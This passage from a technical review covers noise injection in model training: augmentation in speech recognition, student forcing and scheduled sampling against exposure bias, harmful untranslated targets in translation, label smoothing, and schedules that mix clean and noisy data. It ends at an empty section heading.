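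Added noise can still help when the training data is already large and varied. In *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training* (2018), simulated noise improved a model already trained on speech from several applications, reducing its WER from 24.5% to 15.5% on one noisy test set and from 15.6% to 13.9% on another. But combining several kinds of simulated distortion made performance worse.

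Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) examined the same question in *ASR Under Noise* using Whisper, which OpenAI had already trained on a very large and varied collection of speech. They fine-tuned it on about 60 hours each of Javanese and Sundanese, using clean recordings, SpecAugment, or added background sounds at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 20 dB. They tested it with eight types of sound absent from the training noise. The table gives the Large-v3 model's WER for Sundanese.

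| Test speech | Clean training | SpecAugment | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.72% | 3.98% | 4.10% |
| 10 dB | 4.94% | 4.99% | 5.07% |
| 5 dB | 7.08% | 6.49% | 6.16% |
| 0 dB | 12.80% | 11.16% | 9.30% |
| −5 dB | 32.81% | 24.88% | 17.15% |
| −10 dB | 79.05% | 61.77% | 32.23% |

Training with added noise began to reduce errors at signal-to-noise ratios somewhere between 10 and 5 dB, and roughly halved them at −5 dB. SpecAugment had a similar but weaker effect. If all recordings were either clean or at 0 dB, training with noise would reduce the average word error rate once about a tenth of the recordings were at 0 dB.

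Further training also improved Qwen3-ASR, a strong recogniser released in 2026. To build Mega-ASR, Xie and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter version on 2.4 million clips with simulated noise, echo and other damage. The average WER on three noisy benchmarks fell from 7.93% to 6.70%. The simulated clips account for only part of the improvement, because the team also used a staged training schedule and reinforcement learning. On the VOiCES benchmark of speech recorded in rooms, fine-tuning without the full schedule reduced the WER from 8.94% to 8.31%, and the complete method reduced it to 7.35%.

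When training data are scarce, augmentation can also help on ordinary recordings. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) fine-tuned a small Whisper model on 113 hours of speech. Speed changes and added noise together reduced the WER from 34.38% to 27.13%. But a model trained without either reached 28.63% with a higher learning rate and some other changed settings. Much of the apparent gain may therefore reflect a poorly tuned baseline, and the experiment did not test noise without the speed changes.

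### Why speech can tolerate heavy noise

Adding hiss to a recording does not change what the speaker said, so the transcript stays correct. A model can usually still recover the words, because the evidence for each sound is spread over many frequencies and several time steps, and moderate noise leaves some of it audible. Replacing a word with a random one, such as "whale" with "invoice", leaves only misleading evidence at that position.

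If this explains why speech tolerates heavier noise, then noise that causes many errors should still help in training as long as the words remain audible. Yin and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Their model trained on clean speech had a WER of 77% in white noise at 5 dB, yet training at 5 dB worked best for that condition. By contrast, word noise gave poor results at a much lower error rate in Sperber and colleagues' telephone translation model.

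The comparison is limited because Yin's network had no decoder that could fall back on its own previous words, which is the failure Sperber and colleagues suspected. Whisper has such a decoder, but it still benefited from training that included very loud noise.

SpecAugment shows that removing evidence is not always harmful. A half-second time mask can hide a whole word, and the model still has to transcribe it. One likely reason is that a blank area is easy to recognise as missing sound, so the model can use context there and rely on the rest of the recording. A substituted word such as "invoice" is harder to recognise as noise because it looks like any other word. The word-type dropout in Sperber's baseline is closer to SpecAugment because it blanks words instead of replacing them.

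In sound, the nearest equivalent of a false word is another person's voice, which may be harder to learn from than other noise. On the NOIZEUS benchmark at 0 dB, Mega-ASR's training reduced errors for seven of eight background noises. In station noise, for example, the word error rate fell from 29.34% to 21.10%. In babble, the sound of many people talking, it rose from 24.79% to 25.20%. This evidence is weak because the spacing of the scores implies only about 240 words per condition, and Mega-ASR did improve on babble at 5 dB.

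So audible evidence accounts for much of the tolerance, but it matters as well whether a model can tell the noise from the signal.

### Inaudible speech, clean speech and conversation

If noise makes the words in a recording inaudible, training on it teaches the model to guess. Xie and colleagues found that clips with a word error rate (WER) above 70% destabilised Mega-ASR's training, so they discarded those clips. They also observed that errors change from confused words to missing or invented sentences at a WER of about 30%.

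The Javanese results of Pranida and colleagues show what can happen without such a filter. Training with noise reduced Large-v3's WER from 98.30% to 68.47% at −10 dB, made almost no difference at −15 dB, and raised it from 119.07% to 219.07% at −20 dB. A WER above 200% means that the model output many words that nobody had spoken. In Sundanese, noise training still reduced the WER at −20 dB, from 107.27% to 65.07%. Some of the test sounds, such as a clang or a squeak, may be brief enough to leave much of the speech audible even at that ratio. A limit based on a recogniser's errors is therefore safer than a fixed limit in decibels.

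Some loss on clean speech is common even with sensible settings. All four Whisper models lost accuracy on clean Sundanese, from 0.38 points for Large-v3 to 3.45 points for Tiny. Mega-ASR's WER rose from 1.62% to 1.78% on clean audiobooks and from 6.25% to 7.44% on recordings from the European Parliament. To avoid this loss, its developers trained a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original model, which lowered the two error rates to 1.63% and 6.26%.

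Training with added noise also does little for difficulties unrelated to noise. *Candor-LR* (Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested AV-HuBERT, a recogniser trained with added noise, on ordinary video calls. Using sound alone, it had a word error rate of 24.32% on the calls, compared with 1.95% on rehearsed talks. The reference transcripts for the calls came from another recogniser, so some of the counted errors may be mistakes in those transcripts. Even so, training AV-HuBERT on the calls without added noise lowered its word error rate there to 14.81%.

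## Adding noise on the output side

The noise covered so far mostly alters the source text or the recording. Noise on the output side alters either the target or the history, which is the decoder's record of its previous words.

### How one error leads to more

Exposure bias can turn a single error into a chain of errors. *Noise Isn't Always Negative* (Nicolai and Silfverberg, 2020) gives an example from word inflection, the task of producing a given grammatical form of a word. The plural of the German "Nadelbaum" (conifer) is "Nadelbäume". After "Nadelb", a teacher-forced model wrote "m" instead of the fairly rare letter "ä". Its training had not prepared it to continue from "Nadelbm", and it produced "Nadelbmumummue".

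*Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2021) estimated how much exposure bias hurts translation by giving trained models the preceding words of the reference translation at every step instead of their own output. BLEU rose by 1.88 to 2.34 points. This probably overstates the damage from exposure bias, because the reference also reveals which of several good wordings will score well.

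The extra error from a model reading its own output tends to grow as the output gets longer. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one and compared their predictions on responses of more than 100 tokens. The small model's accumulated error grew faster when it read its own output than when it read the correct text.

The harm from exposure bias also depends on the type of output. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that exposure bias may do little harm in text models, but reports a considerable loss of quality in a model that cleans up recordings. Such a model can predict several audio tokens at each time step. If it predicts eight, each with an independent 1% chance of error, about 7.7% of the steps contain at least one error. The question is still open for large language models, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning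 Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that teacher forcing creates a serious mismatch during fine-tuning.

### Student forcing in ten languages

The most direct remedy is to let the decoder read its own predictions during training, which Nicolai and Silfverberg call student forcing. Their models received a word and a grammatical description, such as "run" and "present participle", and had to produce "running". Each training example used student forcing with probability P and teacher forcing otherwise. The target was the correct form in both cases.

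The team tested ten languages: Arabic, Basque, English, Finnish, German, Navajo, Persian, Sanskrit, Turkish and Zulu. They trained separate models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and measured accuracy and edit distance on 1,000 test words. Accuracy is the share of words entirely correct. Edit distance is the number of letter edits needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct form. Writing "archited" for "architected" counts as fully wrong for accuracy but has an edit distance of 3/11, or 0.27.

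Using student forcing for every example gave inconsistent results. Teacher forcing usually had higher accuracy, and student forcing improved edit distance only slightly. Early in training, a model's predictions are so poor that it probably needs some correct histories to learn anything. The team therefore tuned P between 0% and 50% on separate development data, so they could keep teacher forcing for languages that didn't benefit from student forcing.

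The main model was a pointer-generator network, a recurrent model that can either copy a letter from the input or generate one. It uses soft attention, so it can draw on all the input letters at once, with different weights. With 100 training examples, tuned student forcing clearly raised accuracy in five of the ten languages and lowered edit distance in nine. With 1,000 examples, both measures improved modestly in every language. With 10,000, there was less to gain, probably because the training data already included enough letter sequences that few histories were unlike those the model had trained on.

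A second model used hard attention, which focuses on one input letter at a time. It was more accurate than the pointer-generator on the two smaller training sets, and student forcing still helped it, especially with edit distance. The gains were small but grew with the amount of data, which surprised Nicolai and Silfverberg. They suggest, but didn't test, that soft attention provides similar regularization given enough examples, so the pointer-generator no longer needs the noise.

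Student forcing added little to minimum risk training, in which a model samples whole outputs and learns to lower their expected error. That method already exposes a model to its own mistakes. With 100 or 1,000 examples, minimum risk training was about 1% better on average than student forcing but took twice as long.

### Fewer clipped and invented endings

With 100 examples, the teacher-forced English models often cut off the ends of words, producing past tenses such as "archited" for "architected" and "retrosped" for "retrospected". The sequence "ect" didn't occur in the training words. The models had learned that a word can end in "t" or "p" and that "-ed" is a good ending for the past tense, so they skipped the unfamiliar letters. With student forcing, they got both words right, apparently because they had learned that copying the next input letter is usually correct whatever came before.

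Across the languages, student forcing corrected nearly 37% of the errors that inserted letters and 27% of those that deleted them. The average insertion also shrank from 2.5 letters to 1.8, and the average deletion from 2.0 to 1.6. The shorter errors explain why edit distance improved in more languages than accuracy did, since accuracy counts a word with any error as wrong.

Navajo benefited little with any of the models. It adds most of its grammatical markers at the front of the word, where the decoder has not yet copied any letters and so has little history to rely on. It also changes letters inside the stem more often than the other languages do. Zulu uses many prefixes too, but mostly inserts letters without changing the stem, which may be easier to learn. One exception among ten languages is not enough to show which feature matters.

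Choosing between student and teacher forcing once per word gave the best results. Choosing separately for each letter, or changing P (the probability of student forcing) during training, worked less consistently in preliminary tests. At a P of 20%, choosing by word leaves 80% of words with a fully correct history. Choosing by letter would leave only 11% of ten-letter words with no predicted letters, although many of the predictions would be correct. The experiment covers only recurrent models because transformers did extremely poorly with so few examples.

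### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues had proposed the letter-by-letter or word-by-word version five years earlier, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). At each position, training takes three steps:

1. The decoder predicts a word from the history so far.
2. A random draw decides whether this prediction or the correct word joins the history.
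3. The decoder learns to produce the next correct word from that history.

The probability of using the correct word starts near 100% and falls as the model improves. Korakakis and Vlachos got their best results with this formula, in which b is the number of training batches so far and k sets the speed:

probability of the correct word = k / (k + exp(b/k))

With k = 6,000, the probability stays above 90% for about 39,000 batches, reaches 50% at 52,000 and falls below 10% at 65,000.

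The amount of noise also depends on how accurate the model is. If half the history consists of predictions and 95% of these are correct, only 2.5% of the words in the history are wrong. A weak model receives much more noise at the same setting, which is why training starts with correct histories.

Scheduled sampling can slow training considerably. Under teacher forcing, a transformer processes all positions of a sentence at once because the whole history is available in advance. The original scheduled sampling method has to choose each word of the history before it can predict the next, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out. *GenTSE* (2025), a system that isolates one speaker's voice in a recording, instead takes its histories from a frozen copy of the model. The copy runs under teacher forcing, so each prediction follows a correct history. This keeps training stable, but the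 resulting histories contain separate errors rather than chains like "mumummue".

The same principle works for units other than words. *Reason2Decide* (2025) trains a model to classify medical texts and explain its answer. During training, the model gradually shifts from basing its explanations on the correct label to basing them on the label it predicted. *SMORE* (2026) applies scheduled sampling to simulations of physical systems, resetting the simulation to the true state less and less often.

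### Why scheduled sampling can hurt

Korakakis and Vlachos cite two earlier studies, from 2018 and 2019, that found scheduled sampling could reduce quality. Huszár argued on theoretical grounds in 2015 that the method trains a model to ignore its history.

The problem arises when an input has several correct outputs. Suppose that half the translations of "thank you" in a corpus are "vielen Dank" and the other half "danke schön". Under teacher forcing, "Dank" always follows "vielen". Now let the decoder read its own first word with probability p. When it has written "vielen" itself, the reference may just as well be "danke schön", in which case the next target is "schön". The best prediction after "vielen" then becomes:

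probability of "Dank" = 1 − p/2

When p is 50%, the model gives "schön" a 25% probability after "vielen", even though "vielen schön" is nonsensical. When p is 100%, "Dank" and "schön" are equally likely after either first word, so the history no longer helps predict the next word. Inflection avoids most of this problem because a word usually has only one correct form.

Noise in the history can also make the target wrong, because the target depends on position. If the reference is "der große Wal schläft" and the decoder skips "große", its history is "der Wal". The third word of the reference is also "Wal", so the decoder learns to write "der Wal Wal".

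Korakakis and Vlachos tested Huszár's claim on 100 sentence pairs by measuring how much the source and the history contributed to each predicted word. As the history grew longer, teacher-forced models relied on it more, even when it was a random, unrelated sentence. Models trained with scheduled sampling kept relying more on the source. Korakakis and Vlachos consider this an advantage in translation, because the history may contain errors but the source doesn't change. Heavy noise in the source may instead make models rely more on the history, as Sperber and colleagues suspected in their telephone experiment.

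But the models also became worse at using a correct history. The table gives German-to-English BLEU scores when the decoder reads its own output, as in normal use, and when it reads the reference translation.

| Model | Training | Reads its own words | Reads the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Teacher forcing | 26.72 | 28.67 |
| LSTM | Scheduled sampling | 27.35 | 23.59 |
| LSTM | Scheduled sampling with penalty | 27.97 | 26.90 |
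| Transformer | Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Transformer | Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |
| Transformer | Scheduled sampling with penalty | 35.19 | 33.17 |

The team calls this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill during further training. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most under teacher forcing:

penalty = λ × Σⱼ Fⱼ × (new weightⱼ − old weightⱼ)²

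Fⱼ estimates how important weight j was for predicting from correct histories, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, the models kept much of their ability to use a correct history and also translated better in normal use.

In these experiments, ordinary scheduled sampling did improve normal translation. It scored 0.33 to 0.94 points higher than teacher forcing in all eight combinations of two models and four language pairs, and the penalty added another 0.42 to 0.73. People also rated the adequacy of 100 translations on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.23 with teacher forcing, 4.35 with scheduled sampling and 4.41 with the penalty. Forgetting is a plausible explanation for the earlier failures, but this study did not reproduce such a failure.

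A newer result is less favourable. *S²LMR* (2026) trains a retriever, a model that finds passages in a long text, to work in several steps that build on one another. Training on histories with predicted passages gave a score within 0.04 of training on correct histories when the test texts were as long as the training texts, but did noticeably worse on longer ones. The paper attributes this to its training method, which separates correct passages from wrong ones so clearly that a small error in the history rarely changes the next choice, leaving little exposure bias to correct.

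### Random noise in the history

The errors in a history can come from random noise instead of the model. In *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks to forecast a chaotic physical system one step ahead, then fed each forecast back in as the next input. Without regularization, the forecasts became unstable. With random noise added to the inputs during training, they appeared to stay stable indefinitely. The noise moves the input slightly off the system's true path while the target stays on it, so the network learns to correct small deviations from the path. Wikner and colleagues caution that this explanation is only heuristic, since training doesn't include the feedback loop.

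In *LiveGesture* (2026), Saleem, Patel and colleagues applied the same idea to an avatar that gestures as it speaks. Their model generates movements piece by piece from live audio. During training, they sometimes added Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the preceding movements, with a probability drawn between zero and an upper limit. The main error measure compares the statistics of generated and real movements, and lower values are better.

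| Upper limit on the probability of noise | Error measure | Match with the rhythm of speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.57 | 0.794 |
| 0.3 | 4.67 | 0.773 |
| 0.5 | 5.30 | 0.760 |

More noise gave worse results, but the comparison didn't include a version without noise, so we can't tell whether the smallest amount helped. Another kind of corruption in the same system, masking the preceding movements for which the model's confidence is lowest, does appear to help. Removing it raised the error from 4.57 to 4.98. An upper limit of 0.5 on the masked share worked better than 0.3, 0.7 or 1. The best limit for one kind of history noise therefore doesn't reliably predict the best limit for another.

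### Targets that teach a model to copy

Errors in the target can do far more damage. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, studied why text collected from the web harmed neural translation. Adding such text to a clean German-to-English corpus of equal size lowered a recurrent model's BLEU score from 27.2 to 17.3, but raised the score of an older statistical system, which translated with tables of phrases, by 1.2 points. They examined 200 of the web sentence pairs by hand and found only 23% acceptable.

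They then imitated five kinds of error separately: sentences paired with the wrong translation, shuffled words, text in a third language, untranslated sentences, and very short segments. They added each kind to the full clean corpus in amounts from 5% to 100% of its size. Wrong pairings lowered BLEU by up to 1.9 points, while short segments of up to five words mostly raised it slightly. For three kinds of error, they could put the fault on either the source or the target side. The table shows the change in BLEU when there were as many faulty pairs as clean ones.

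| Error | In the German source | In the English target |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| French text | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Untranslated text | −0.3 | −24.0 |

Untranslated targets, which pair a German sentence with a copy of itself, severely hurt performance even in small amounts. Adding 5% lowered the score by 9.6 points to 17.6, and adding 20% lowered it to 5.6. At 20%, the neural model returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged, while the statistical system lost only 0.2 points and almost never copied a whole sentence.

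A model can copy most sentences even when only about one training pair in six is a copy. Khayrallah and Koehn suggest that it overfits the copied pairs, since scores on development data rose at first and then collapsed. The way a decoder searches for its output probably contributes. Suppose a model gives a 5% probability to starting a copy and then copies every further word with near certainty, so that the whole copy has a probability of about 5%. A correct translation shares its probability with many other wordings. If it has 20 words and each has a probability of 80%, the whole translation has a probability of only about 1%, so a search for the most probable sentence would choose the copy. Khayrallah and Koehn cite a study by Ott and colleagues that fits this explanation, because it found that copied training pairs did more harm when the search was wider.

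Developers can easily remove pairs whose two sides are identical, but near-copies are harder to find. Some identical pairs are legitimate, such as names that both languages spell the same way.

### Errors in inflection data

Inflection models can tolerate some wrong examples and occasionally benefit from them. In *An Investigation of Noise in Morphological Inflection*, Wiemerslage, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied training data that a program extracted from Bible translations without human help. Many examples paired unrelated words, as if "wraps" were a form of "warp". Others had the wrong grammatical label, as if "cried" were the present tense of "cry".

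The team trained four kinds of model on German, Icelandic, Russian and Swedish, starting with only the correct examples and adding the faulty ones in ten steps. Accuracy tended to rise in every language except German, most consistently for an LSTM and a transformer without a copy mechanism. The correct examples contained little variety, so even faulty ones may have taught the models something new.

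To check this, Wiemerslage and colleagues replaced the correct examples with more varied ones from a database of word forms. With all the faulty examples still included, the LSTM's average accuracy rose from 23.32% to 47.38%. With the more varied examples, adding faulty ones generally lowered accuracy, except in Russian, where most models were fairly robust. Accuracy fell least for the LSTM and most for a model that edits the input word letter by letter, probably because a pair like "warp" and "wraps" trains that model to make edits that make no sense for other words.

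Wrong grammatical labels were the most common fault but did relatively little harm. One reason is that German, Icelandic and Swedish often use the same form for different labels, so an example with the wrong label can still have the right answer. The comparison between fault types is approximate because the team identified the faults automatically and each type added a different number of examples.

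### When noise in the target is safe

These experiments broadly support the rule that noise is safer in a model's input than in the output it is trained to produce. The rule also fits the results of Vaibhav and colleagues, whose translation model learned to make spelling mistakes from errors on the target side. But shuffling words did more harm in the source than in the target, and the wrong labels in the inflection data show that input errors can't always be separated from output errors. If "cry" with the label "present" is paired with "cried", either the label or the answer could be wrong.

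A more precise test is whether the faulty pairs teach the model a consistent wrong answer to inputs it will receive in use. Untranslated German targets do, but untranslated English sources don't, because they teach the model to copy English and the test sentences are German. French targets fall in between. Even when half the training targets were French, only 6.7% of the output sentences were, which Khayrallah and Koehn attribute to the different subject matter of the French data.

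Noise without a consistent pattern is less dangerous. If training replaces a fraction ε of the target words with words drawn evenly from a vocabulary of V words, the best possible prediction for a word that was certain before becomes:

- correct word: 1 − ε + ε/V
- every other word: ε/V

With an ε of 10% and a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the correct word still has a probability of just over 90%, and each wrong word has about 0.0003%. The model becomes less confident, but its top prediction stays the same.

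Label smoothing uses these probabilities directly as the target instead of drawing random words. It has the same average effect on the loss without the randomness, and it leaves the history correct. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, used an ε of 10% and reported that it improved BLEU even though the model's probabilities fitted the test text less well. Soft targets, which spread probability over several words, can also carry information. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's probabilities which alternatives are reasonable. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) examines why mixing soft targets with single correct answers works, and derives an upper bound on the exposure bias that remains.

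Reward-augmented maximum likelihood, which Norouzi and colleagues introduced in 2016, corrupts whole target sequences on purpose. It draws each training target with a probability proportional to:

exp(score / τ)

The score measures how close the altered sequence is to the reference, and τ sets the amount of noise. Small errors are therefore more likely than any particular large one, so the model learns to assign more probability to a nearly correct sequence than to an unrelated one. Gains have been reported in speech recognition and translation.

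The method needs careful tuning because so many errors are possible. If the score is minus the number of substituted words and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, a τ of 0.08 replaces about 3.6% of the target words, while a τ of 0.1 replaces about 31%. Under ordinary teacher forcing, the altered sequence is also the decoder's input history, so τ also determines how much noise that input contains.

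## Mixing clean and noisy examples, and timing the noise

After choosing a kind and amount of noise, a developer still has to decide what share of the training examples to corrupt, and when. The share matters even in the linear example with the target 2x. Suppose a fraction q of the examples has input noise of variance s² and the rest are clean:

expected loss = (2 − w)² + q × s²w²

This is lowest at a slope of 2/(1 + qs²), so corrupting half the examples with noise of variance 1 gives the same line as corrupting all of them with noise of variance 0.5. Small noise behaves roughly like this in any smooth model, but heavy noise doesn't, because training on one sentence missing half its words has a different effect from training on two sentences each missing a quarter.

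The formula doesn't depend on the order of the examples. If training ends with enough clean data, the slope returns to 2 whatever came before. Timing can still matter in a neural network, because training usually stops before it has fully converged and because an early phase can influence which of many about equally good settings of the weights the network reaches.

| Schedule | What the model receives | Main risk |
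|---|---|---|
| Constant mixture | Clean and noisy examples side by side throughout | Too large a noisy share lowers accuracy on clean input |
| Clean first, noisy later | Noise only in the last stage | The model forgets details it learned from clean data |
| Noisy first, clean later | Noise only in the first stage | The model loses its robustness again |
| Decaying noise | Less and less noise | Little regularization late in training, when overfitting is most likely |
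| Alternating phases | Several switches between clean and noisy data | Sudden jumps in the loss, and a result that depends on the phase in which training stops |

Training on noisy data last is convenient when a trained model already exists. Vaibhav and colleagues raised their parliamentary model's BLEU score on Reddit text from 14.42 to 22.49 by fine-tuning it on 10,000 real Reddit pairs. Sperber and colleagues also used noisy data last in their telephone experiment, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their grammar correction models on synthetic errors first. The tasks differ too much for these results to show which order is better.

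### Keeping some examples clean

In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) measured how much a constant mixture of clean and noisy examples reduces translation quality. They trained English-to-German transformers on 5 million sentence pairs and corrupted a random share of the English sentences by dropping about 10% of the words, blanking another 10%, and shuffling the rest so that no word moved more than three positions. The table gives BLEU scores on two sets of clean news text.

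| Test set | No noisy sentences | 20% noisy | 80% noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| 2017 | 28.1 | 27.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 |

On the 2017 test, corrupting the last fifth of the clean sentences lowered the score by 1.4 points, more than corrupting the first four fifths had. The 2012 test showed no such sharp drop. Yin and colleagues saw a similar benefit from leaving some speech recordings clean. Keeping a modest share of examples clean therefore seems to give a lot of protection, but Caswell and colleagues didn't test on noisy text, so we can't tell from their scores which share is best overall.

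### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, tested alternating clean and noisy training on image classifiers. Their main schedule adds one noisy epoch (a pass over the training data) after every five clean ones, although their table lists 20 noisy epochs in 100, which would be one after every four clean ones. They used either Gaussian noise or impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen pixel values to the minimum or maximum.

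Switching to noisy images can make the gradient much larger, especially late in training, when clean gradients are small. If the noise hides the image completely, the opposite happens, because the gradients of different images point in random directions and cancel out. Wiemann and colleagues therefore multiply each noisy update by:

0.4 × (average gradient size in the last clean epoch) / (size of the current noisy gradient)

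If clean gradients averaged 2 in size and a noisy one has a size of 8, the factor is 0.1. The rescaled gradient then has a size of 0.8, or 40% of the clean average.

They trained a WideResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They also fine-tuned two pre-trained models, a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a vision transformer (ViT), on ImageNet, which has larger images in 1,000 classes. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. The corrupted images cover 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and noise, and the shifted images are artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

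| Model | Training noise | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted, without noise types | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | None | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 | – |
| WideResNet | Gaussian | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 | – |
| WideResNet | Impulse | 24.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 | – |
| ResNet50 | None | 25.8 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 63.2 |
| ResNet50 | Gaussian | 25.5 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 62.4 |
| ResNet50 | Impulse | 25.1 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 61.8 |
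| ViT | None | 20.1 | 69.5 | 67.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT | Gaussian | 19.5 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
| ViT | Impulse | 20.0 | 67.7 | 65.7 | 54.7 |

The models improved on blur, weather and other damage unlike the training noise, so they had learned more than how to handle noise. The size of the benefit varied widely, though, and ResNet50 still misclassified about 87% of corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, the improvement on clean images was slightly less than twice its standard error. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, but is a less likely explanation given that all three models improved.

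In the study, AugMix, which combines several alterations of each training image, was a stronger defence than alternating noise. AugMix alone lowered the WideResNet's error on corrupted images to 36.9%, and adding alternating Gaussian noise lowered it further, to 35.3%. In a few combinations, noise made results worse. With Cutout, which masks a patch of each image, impulse noise raised the vision transformer's error on clean images from 19.9% to 20.3%.

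### Is it the alternation that helps?

Wiemann and colleagues varied how often noisy epochs occurred in training on CIFAR-100. The scores for the standard setting differ by about a point from those in the main experiment.

| Noisy epochs in 100 | Gaussian: clean | Gaussian: corrupted | Impulse: clean | Impulse: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 25.4 | 51.3 |
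| 20 | 25.0 | 46.3 | 24.9 | 50.4 |
| 33 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 25.3 | 49.0 |
| 50 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 25.3 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 56.0 |

Adding noise in more of the training epochs made the models more robust, up to half of the epochs. With noise in every epoch, errors on clean images rose steeply, and the model trained on impulse noise did worse on corrupted images than the model trained without noise. Removing the last of the clean data did disproportionate harm, as it did in the translation experiment.

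The gain on clean images depends on the rescaling. Without it, the clean error was 27.6% with Gaussian noise and 26.0% with impulse noise, both higher than the 25.7% from clean training. Errors on corrupted images fell further, to 43.1% and 47.2%. Larger noisy updates therefore have much the same effect as more frequent noise, improving results on corrupted images but worsening them on clean ones.

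In a separate experiment, the team compared seven schedules: only clean data, only noisy data, clean before noisy, noisy before clean, a "golden-sample" schedule, steadily decaying noise, and alternation. This time they alternated ten clean epochs with five noisy ones and corrupted each pixel with 65% probability. Alternation reached the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy images. Clean-before-noisy training did not reach an accurate solution on clean images, and noisy-before-clean training later lost its robustness. The paper shows these results only as curves. It reports alternation's advantage on noisy images for training that stops during a noisy phase, so stopping in a clean phase may not give the same robustness.

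The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, a constant mixture of clean and noisy examples. Over one cycle, many small clean steps followed by many small noisy ones move the network to nearly the same place as the same steps in mixed order. Any advantage of alternation must therefore come from how far the network moves within a phase. Wiemann and colleagues argue that noisy epochs push the network out of narrow minima of the loss and that clean epochs restore its fit to accurate data. This is plausible, but a mixture with one noisy image in five and equally small noisy updates might do just as well. Until someone tests that, the results support adding a moderate amount of noise with reduced influence more firmly than they support alternation.

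### The penalty from impulse noise

Wiemann and colleagues also derived how the two kinds of noise affect the loss. Impulse noise replaces each pixel, with probability σ, with either 0 (black) or 1 (white), each equally likely. A pixel of value x therefore changes by σ(½ − x) on average. With σ = 0.65, a bright pixel of 0.9 loses 0.26 on average, while a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 is equally likely to become lighter or darker.

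Inserting these changes into a Taylor expansion of the loss L gives:

expected loss ≈ L + σ Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ) Lᵢ + ½ σ Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²) Lᵢᵢ

Here Lᵢ and Lᵢᵢ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to pixel i. Gaussian noise is zero on average, so its first-order term disappears and only a curvature term remains:

expected loss ≈ L + ½ s² Σᵢ Lᵢᵢ

This formula is consistent with Bishop's finding that Gaussian noise penalises the gradient of the network's output, although it contains the curvature of the loss instead. For squared error, that curvature, Lᵢᵢ, equals 2yᵢ² − 2r yᵢᵢ, and substituting this expression gives both of Bishop's terms.

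The first-order term for impulse noise is harder to interpret. Wiemann and colleagues show that it cannot exceed a product that includes the size of the loss gradient, and they conclude that impulse noise makes a model less sensitive to its input. But the term can be negative, and then a larger gradient lowers the expected loss. The term directly favours a low loss on images with less contrast. The derivation also omits products of changes in different pixels, which are proportional to σ². At σ = 0.65, σ² is about 0.42, so these products may not be negligible.

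ResNet50 generally did better with impulse noise, and the vision transformer with Gaussian noise. The team suggests that impulse noise stops convolutional networks from relying on single pixels, whereas Gaussian noise makes transformers use local detail more. The experiments covered only three architectures, which is little evidence for a general rule.

### Schedules for sequence models

All of these classifiers assign one label to a whole image, so they have no decoder that could learn to neglect an unreliable source. Sperber and colleagues suspected that this had happened in their telephone model. A long noisy phase might have the same effect on a translation model, and it is unclear whether a later clean phase would correct it. The derivation, like Bishop's, applies to numerical inputs and not directly to text.

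Earlier results on sequence models give only indirect evidence about when to add noise. *Refining Czech GEC* got its best results when the errors in the last training stage were all real, which favours using artificial noise first when real examples are available.

Wei, Qadeer and Stinis (2026) use a more elaborate schedule in *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling*. They simulate only some of a physical system's variables and train a sequence model, Mamba, to predict the combined effect of the rest from the history of the simulated variables. In most of their experiments, the model trains on correct histories but in use reads histories generated by the simulation, so it faces a form of exposure bias.

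Wei and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0005 to the network's normalised inputs to prepare it for these errors, and leave the targets unchanged. They use no noise in the first 10% of training or in the last 20%, so a run of 30,000 steps has noise from step 3,000 to step 24,000. The three phases are meant for early fitting, robustness and final refinement. Their account of the schedule doesn't compare it with constant noise or no noise, so it gives developers one way to time the noise without showing that this timing works best.

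The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter as much as the timing of the noise. In three of their four experiments, it rises during the first 12% of training and then falls along a cosine curve. By the time the noise stops, the learning rate has dropped to about an eighth of its peak. The final clean phase therefore changes the network much less than its length suggests, which may help preserve the robustness the network has gained. Sperber and colleagues also used a low learning rate when they trained a finished model further with added noise. Anyone who compares schedules without accounting for the learning rate can easily mistake the effect of step size for the effect of timing.

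### When noise marks the artificial examples

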